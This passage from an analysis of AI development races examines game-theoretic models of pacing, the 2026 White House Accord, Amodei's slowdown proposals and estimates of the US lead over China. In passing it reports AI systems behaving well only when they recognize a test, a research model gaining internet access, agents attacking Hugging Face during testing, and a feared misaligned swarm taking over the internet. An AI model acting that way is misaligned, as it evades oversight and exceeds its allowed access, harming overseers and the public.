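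A firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no more than about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Secrecy therefore makes pacing hardest to sustain when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

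This seems to contradict the earlier model, in which information makes teams take more risks. The difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what their rivals do, so the fear of starting a race discourages them from cheating. Armstrong's teams cannot respond, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by working inside companies and tracking their progress.

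### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan tries to quantify the effect of racing by adding rivals to his formula for hazard. In his model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs are level.

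The labs have two reasons to go faster than they would if they acted together. A lab that speeds up endangers the other two but counts only its own loss, and it also takes some of their chance of winning the prize. Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same share of research for every lab and maximizes their joint payoff. Under this rule, the labs would accept a month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab would need a cut of 0.0825. Of that, 0.0025 offsets the loss from waiting, 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

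He then removes each reason in turn:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but speed does not help them win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs race for the prize, but count the danger to all three | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
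| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already take into account the danger they pose to each other, removing the contest lowers it by only 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The two shares average 65%. Each reason for haste makes the other stronger, so no single percentage fully describes how much the contest matters.

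The common rule in this model almost completely halts capability research. The labs find it attractive partly because they are patient, discounting the future by 3% a year, and partly because the model leaves out what they earn from customers along the way. The version that caps the delay at a year is a better guide to what companies might accept, but it leaves much more risk.

### How far can Gan's numbers be trusted?

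The 18 months and the three labs are assumptions from the same scenario as the 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much speed must help them in the contest for them to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if labs raced at that pace for the reasons he describes, not that competition would produce an 18-month race. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on other assumptions, including how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous.

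The results depend more on some inputs than on others. If full speed would take 36 months rather than 18, the common rule would still lengthen the period to 84 months and leave a 4% probability of catastrophe. If speed helped half as much in the contest, racing labs would take 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it helped twice as much, they would take about 15 months and the probability would be 81%.

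The number of labs also matters. In Gan's model, two racing labs would take 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four would take about 15 months, with an 81% probability. This is not a clear argument for merging developers into a national project, because Gan keeps each lab's computing power the same when he changes the number of labs, whereas a merged developer would combine its members' computing power.

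The argument depends most on the starting risk. If full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap rather than 65%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the labs would race at least as hard as Gan assumes even if speed did not help them win the prize. His equations imply that at a starting risk of about 4%, a common rule designed only for the labs' benefit would also let them spend half their computing power on capability research.

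Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%, but he expects the risk from a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates. If the risk is near the bottom of that range, the labs have little selfish reason to slow down, even if they all did so together. The case for a slowdown would then rest mainly on the harm to everyone else, which the labs in Gan's analysis do not count.

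### What if labs published everything?

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the others and add to the danger they all share. In the model, each lab therefore weighs speed against danger as the whole industry would, and voluntarily slows to the pace the common rule would set.

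In Gan's ideal case, openness discourages research by removing the reward for it, even though published findings make research easier for others. This is almost the opposite of the usual worry that publishing advances speeds everyone up. Real openness falls well short of this ideal. A lab can keep a head start by publishing late or get ahead by keeping some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever it does publish. Most leading Chinese developers release their model weights and still compete hard, but weights reveal much less than a lab's complete findings would. Gan's argument is a good reason to consider how openness affects incentives, but it gives little reason to expect today's open releases to slow anyone down.

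### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack other systems
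- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. They wrote that making the steps law "may make sense" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not say what auditors must test. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’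 accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race. The accord sets no limit on how much computing power a company uses for capability research, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Writing the four promises into law would not change this, because none of them concerns speed.

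The accord could still make the race safer. Suppose it led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. In Gan's model, the labs would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would speed up, which would cancel roughly 26–34% of the benefit. These improvements are substantial, but a common rule with the same 25% safety share would lower the probability to about 4%.

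Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about how safety research affects speed, because their model gives it a different role. In Gan's model, safety research makes every speed less dangerous, so labs lose less by hurrying. Fudenberg and Koh instead model it as raising the speed at which firms can advance without danger, which reduces what firms lose by holding back. Real safety research probably does both.

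The outside audits might also help with hidden capabilities. If auditors told rivals or the public how advanced a company's internal AI systems were, other companies would learn sooner that it was racing. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. It also did little to reduce the sense that everything depends on winning. At the signing, Trump said "you're probably not going to have a second place", IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Judging by the models, companies that believe this will be less willing to slow down.

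### What do people do in a race?

Modellers assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what real people did. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They also earned a small payment, in units worth £0.02:

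| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 units each. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

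The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64% of the time.

The rules help to explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 units. If both players always choose Unsafe, each expects about 7. Taking a little risk is therefore very tempting, but if each player keeps responding to the other, both can end up much worse off.

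After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 57%. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they excluded the player's first choice (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly higher for players who were ahead to choose Unsafe again. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

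The rival's last move was a much better predictor. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. But it is only an association, because each choice also depends on what happened earlier in the race.

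The experiment cannot show whether racing makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. A comparison group developing the technology alone would have provided much better evidence. Unlike a catastrophe, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Players also earned more per round when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe.

### Do real developers behave like this?

A frontier developer has more at stake than £2, as well as lawyers, customers and a board of directors, all of which may make it more careful than a participant in an online game. But it also has investors, and employees whose careers depend on staying ahead, so it may be under much more pressure to hurry.

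Safety and speed may conflict less often than in the models. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, every increase in safety reduces a team's score by the same amount. But customers want AI that follows instructions and does not damage their systems, so a company can make money by fixing some kinds of misbehavior. This incentive is weaker for problems that customers do not notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Competition might therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use while leaving unsolved the problems that worry people most about advanced AI.

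However, the models assume that developers know how dangerous their AI is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see the safety threshold and know how quickly the hazard rises above it, but real developers have to guess. If two companies would be wise to pace but one wrongly believes the danger is small, that company will race, and the other may feel it has to follow. The least worried developer can then determine how fast everyone moves. Better evidence about the danger could slow a race even if the commercial rewards stayed the same.

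The most direct evidence would be records of how long developers test their models and whether they cut that time when a rival is about to release something. A few public decisions offer weaker, mixed evidence. MercoPress cites a BBC report that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the accord, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides caution. But Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down unilaterally. The models of racing would lead one to expect this from a company worried about its rivals, although Amodei gives a different reason.

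It is also hard to tell whether competition caused the failures of 2026. A company in a hurry might be more likely to set up a test badly or take months to notice an incident, as happened at Anthropic, but a company without rivals could make the same mistakes. To blame competition, an investigator would need to show that staff skipped or shortened a check because of a deadline, or that similar mistakes became more common as rivals got closer.

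The auditors that companies promised to hire under the accord could collect this kind of evidence. They could record how many days each model spent in testing, which tests the company left out and who decided that the model was ready. Publishing these records after each release would let outsiders check whether testing got shorter as the race tightened, and would reveal few technical secrets.

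## Can the leader slow down without losing its lead?

A developer far ahead of its rivals should be able to take more care than one that is nearly level with them. This suggests a strategy that combines the two frames, in which a developer gains a lead and then uses part of it to work on safety. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, wants the United States to build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritize safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend about six months of a two-year lead checking the AI was an earlier version of this strategy.

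Amodei wants American companies to start slowing down now, while their government works to keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He accepts that the size of the lead limits how much they can slow down. If they slow down more than the lead allows, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

A country gains more time overall for safety work by slowing its rival than by speeding up. Suppose it speeds up, reaches a certain level of capability six months early, and then stops for six months of safety work. Researchers have a stronger model to study during the stop, but they gain no time overall, because the country moves past that level on the same date as it would have without the rush. If the country instead slowed its rival by six months, it could spend six months on safety without having rushed first.

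### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Frontier developers give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
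2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow down, although they do not slow anyone down themselves. The lead matters most in the second step, when democracies would slow down but China would not.

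Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and better security for model weights to protect the lead. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks such measures could widen it over the next three to five years. But he also fears that a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months, so the first slowdown would have to rely mostly on the lead American companies already have.

In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for laws on frontier AI:

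- **Risk assessments** when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and audits** by a government agency or approved outsiders, with the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators** in every frontier company.
- **A waiting period** of 60–90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor. An agency could extend it.
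- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** An authority could stop a company from training or deploying a model that did not meet them.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI from speeding up its own development uncontrollably and give people time to study each model. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence.

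Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but worries that companies could satisfy the rules without becoming safer, for example by writing risk reports to please the regulator or passing tests too easy to matter. He also says companies have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious problem for the strategy because a country that gives up some of its lead needs to know that companies are using the time well.

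Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop AI projects. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. His worry about officials is reasonable, but the one about newcomers is weaker because the rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A newcomer would still face them once it caught up.

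### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The true lead may be longer. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this. The measured lead also depends on the type of test. Havard Tveit Ihle, a researcher whose analysis is described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Chinese developers may be training their models for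 the public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

The gap also changes quickly. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and finding it harder to copy American models.

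The Institute for Progress estimates a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average. It calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives the leader 13 months, and that distillation lets followers recover 6.5 of them.

That agreement depends on the 16-fold figure, and other estimates are lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. If each doubling of the advantage adds about three months to the lead, as the Institute's figures imply, a nine-fold advantage gives about ten months and a five-fold advantage about eight.

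If computing power gives American developers an eight-month lead, distillation could hardly be recovering 6.5 months of it, because Chinese models would then be less than two months behind. Either the ratio is too low for the companies that matter, distillation helps less than the Institute thinks, or American developers have some other advantage. The estimates also cover different years and different sets of chips, so they may conflict less than they appear to.

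### Why might a slower leader slow its follower?

Distillation is one form of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, a term from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A follower in AI can also adopt methods that the leader has shown to work, read its published research or steal its secrets. Training data and practice tasks that are expensive when new may be much cheaper a few months later.

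Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, can greatly improve the weaker model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. American developers at the frontier have no better model to copy, so they spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. A company that distills their models can get some of the resulting skill with far less computing power.

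But a follower can only copy models that the leader has already built, so if the leader slows down, the follower has fewer new advances to copy and has to do more of the work itself. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, he thought distillation could at best help the company keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

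Some people think drafting matters less than this. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a new reasoning model a good start, but says it is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. If so, a US slowdown would slow China less.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these measures. They can still see much of what a model does when it writes software, including the code it produces and the tools it uses. Coding seems to be the skill Chinese developers have copied most, and it is the one that helps most with building better AI.

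### How long could the leader stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes drafting in a model of a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress through its own research, at speed a, and through drafting, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, and a stays constant, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose both countries gain 10 points of capability a month, and the follower is 60 points, or six months, behind. The follower gets two of its 10 monthly points from its own research and eight from drafting, so δ is 8/60, or about 13%.

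When the leader stops, the follower still gains two points a month from its own research, but it gains less from drafting as the gap shrinks. After six months, the follower has closed about 41 points and is gaining only four and a half points a month. It needs roughly six more months to close the other 19. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about 12 months before the follower catches up.

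Gan's full model, in which AI speeds up research, gives similar results. Gan took two figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a six-month lead and the 12 months a follower would need to catch a leader that has stopped. He then calculated how much drafting would make them consistent, and found that the follower would get 81% of its initial progress that way. Because the 12 months was an assumption, the 81% is not independent evidence that a leader could stop for a year before being caught.

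The Institute for Progress figures provide a rough check on Gan's 12 months. China would catch up in about 6.5 months if it kept its present speed after the United States stopped, but it might take about 13 months if it had to rely entirely on its own computing power. Gan's figure is near the top of that range.

The result depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from drafting. If drafting accounted for 41% and the follower's own research for the rest, Gan's follower would catch up in 7.6 months. With no drafting, it would catch up in six. If Beren is right, a long pause would be riskier than in Gan's main example.

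In the simple example, the leader could also halve its speed to five points a month instead of stopping. The gap would shrink toward 22.5 points, and the follower would also slow to five points a month because it would have less to copy. The follower would end up four and a half months behind instead of six. The leader would keep most of its lead in months, but it could then stop for only about seven months before the follower caught up, compared with 12 at the start.

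If the leader's research becomes slower than the follower's own research, the follower will eventually overtake it. In Gan's full model, the leader can spend as little as 0.85% of its computing power on capability research, instead of 50%, and still finish first. But the follower draws level at the very end, which would leave the leader no time to respond if anything went wrong.

### When could caution raise the global risk?

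A leader that slows down reduces the danger from its own AI, but the follower may be building dangerous AI too. In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. He calculates the probability that either country causes a catastrophe, using two alternative assumptions about when the danger ends. In his main case, it ends when one country reaches the most advanced level of AI, perhaps because that country can then defend the world against the other's AI. In the alternative, the other country's development remains dangerous until that country reaches the same level.

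| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
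| Does research with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |
| Limits the monthly risk from its own AI | 97% | 99% |

In Gan's main case, the last two policies make the world less safe than a race does. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. But they delay development mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels before the leader finishes. Under the monthly limit, the leader's contribution to global risk falls from 67% to 49%, while the follower's rises from 13% to 47%.

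This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because his waiting period would also make researchers use older models, and his rising safety standards could work much like a limit on risk. The leader would lose more progress to a fixed waiting period as AI development sped up, so the largest losses would come near the end. Gan's results support slowing down earlier, when the follower is still less capable, and using the freed computing power for safety.

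But they do not show that Amodei's rules would backfire. The two harmful policies are worse than racing only in the main case, which assumes that the leader's arrival makes the follower's AI safe, a very large benefit to finishing first. If the danger continues, neither policy is worse than racing or helps much. Amodei wants to slow China at the same time. In Gan's main case, halving the rate of drafting would let the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 29% to 18%.

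Cutting off drafting helps the leader in this calculation because the follower's own research stays as weak as before. If the leader instead discovered that drafting had never mattered much, that would be bad news, because it would mean the follower's own research was stronger than it seemed.

All these probabilities start from a very dangerous scenario. Gan also treats the follower's effort as fixed, but a real follower might respond to the leader's policy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as saying that Amodei's proposal was meant to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If China's leaders agreed with the newspaper, they might spend more on AI just as the United States slowed down.

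### Should companies limit research or delay releases?

ChinaTalk compares two ways for American companies to hold back. They could limit what goes into research, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to build AI. Or they could develop new models as fast as before but test them for longer before release.

Limits on research would shrink the lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its progress. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese rival, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If both companies normally used the same share of their computing power for research, the American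 one could cut its research computing by about 70% and still keep pace.

Release delays might not reduce the lead at all. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold back every model for an extra six months. The Chinese developers would then have to learn from older models, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk does not expect all of those sales to go to Chinese rivals.

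Delaying a release protects the public from a dangerous product and gives defenders time to fix software, but it does not slow the growth of capability inside the company. A longer delay would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. It would also widen the gap between what a company has built and what its rivals know about, which makes a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

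Limits on research do more to address misalignment, while release delays better protect the lead, so it makes sense to combine them, as ChinaTalk also suggests. Companies would still need outside monitors on site, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether an unreleased model had only been tested for six months or had been used to help build the next one.

### What have companies and the US government done?

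In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI explained that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was a response to that failure and lasted only about 5% of a seven-month lead.

Parrack points out that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have together set OpenAI back by weeks or months. He argues that if a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might slow the United States little or not at all overall. This is plausible, but it depends on how many of the setbacks came from haste, which nobody has measured.

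Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

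Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it may use the model for safety work but not for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so at that rate the longer period would keep its newest model, and often the one before it, out of capability research.

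Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6–12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But the delay has probably shortened the American lead by much less than six weeks, because that lead depends on whichever American company is most advanced, and Anthropic's American competitors have not stopped. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. By delaying, Anthropic has mainly risked its position among American companies.

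Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued small-scale research during the delay. The company also has no obligation to repeat the delay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, no longer commits it to slow down if its rivals don't. That change makes sense if a pause by one company only lets others overtake it, but it also means that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgment each time.

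Investors at least did not punish the company. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that its shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the price may have risen for other reasons.

The US government has been less willing to slow AI development. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump rejected the slowdown in September and called warnings about AI safety a "sick conspiracy". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize by supporting the slowdown. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei still agree on keeping China from catching up. The government has since endorsed a voluntary safety accord and tightened its rules on chips to help gain a lead, but neither measure limits how fast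 American companies develop AI.

Congress may take up the question in January, when its new members arrive. Amodei's principles will compete with stricter proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban would not depend on the United States keeping a temporary lead, but it would leave the country exposed if China built such AI anyway.

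### Is any lead large enough to spend?

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so it would feel more comfortable slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, but nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she concluded, the answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. If so, the country could keep extending its lead and never use it for safety.

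David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, reasoned this way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". When a new Chinese model did well in July, he argued that it showed the United States should not slow AI with excessive regulation. But someone who thinks every month counts with a nine-month lead may think the same with an 18-month lead. Qian suspects that anxiety about China drives such judgments more than measurements do.

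Several writers think the United States already has a large enough lead to allow some caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years, and that safety rules would reduce that lead very little. Zvi also thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead.

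The best reason for this view comes from Parrack, who thinks the main American advantage is computing power, not a few months of research. The United States would still have its chips if it slowed its research. Even if Chinese models caught up, it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. The argument is weaker if China's models become much better than America's, since more copies of a worse model may not make up the difference. It also depends on export controls continuing to work.

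Officials still have good reasons to keep part of the lead in reserve. The measured gap has varied between four and 14 months, so a government that plans for the average might have much less time than it expects. China could also erase much of the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, so Parrack wants companies to use some of the extra time from a slowdown to improve their security, which would help protect the lead.

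A government could answer Qian's objection by deciding in advance how much of its lead to give up. For example, it might keep six months of catch-up time in reserve and use half of any time beyond that for safety. With Gan's catch-up time of 12 months, this rule would allow a three-month pause. With the 7.6 months he calculates for a follower that relies less on drafting, it would allow less than a month. The government would therefore need regular, independent estimates of catch-up time as well as of the present gap. Publishing the rule beforehand would make it harder for officials to demand a larger lead each time they reached their target.

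## Could rival countries agree to slow down together?

A leading country can slow down alone only until its rival catches up. If both slow down, neither gains on the other, so they can stay slow for longer. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. But the two countries could extend their pause to 24 months, which would lower the probability to 7%.

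These figures apply only if the danger ends when one country reaches the most advanced level of AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous after that, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, partly because that country learns about safety more slowly. An agreement would help much more if the countries also shared what they learned about safety.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

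Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the choice as people who favor racing see it. In each cell, the first number is your country's payoff and the second is the rival's. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each country, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter.

| Your country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

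This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country gains by breaking them. Restraint would be worthwhile only if racing carried a large enough penalty.

Besides lowering the payoffs for racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because countries could also gain by working together. The result is a different game:

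| Your country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them could catch a hare alone.

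Even when both countries would rather cooperate, an agreement needs more trust the worse it would be to lose. With the numbers in the table, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If holding back while the rival raced were worth −4 rather than 0, your country would need to be about 71% confident, even though the order of the payoffs would be the same.

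The weakest step in the argument is raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase by the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, so the 5 is the payoff from an arrangement that already works, not evidence that countries could achieve one. In practice, the outcome depends on how governments see the choice. If one of them is convinced that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, which gives the other good reason to race too.

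This is also why the two authors think that a country that races pushes its rival to race too. It gives the rival a reason to fear domination and makes mutual restraint look hopeless. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. When they wrote in 2025, they did not think a race to artificial general intelligence had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away the weights of many of their best models. An American decision to race could therefore lead China to start racing.

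### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races might lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They think the United States would be taking these risks against an opponent that does not yet seem to be racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements and actions do not clearly show that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Two of the three also wrote the paper with the payoff tables, so the two papers are not independent.

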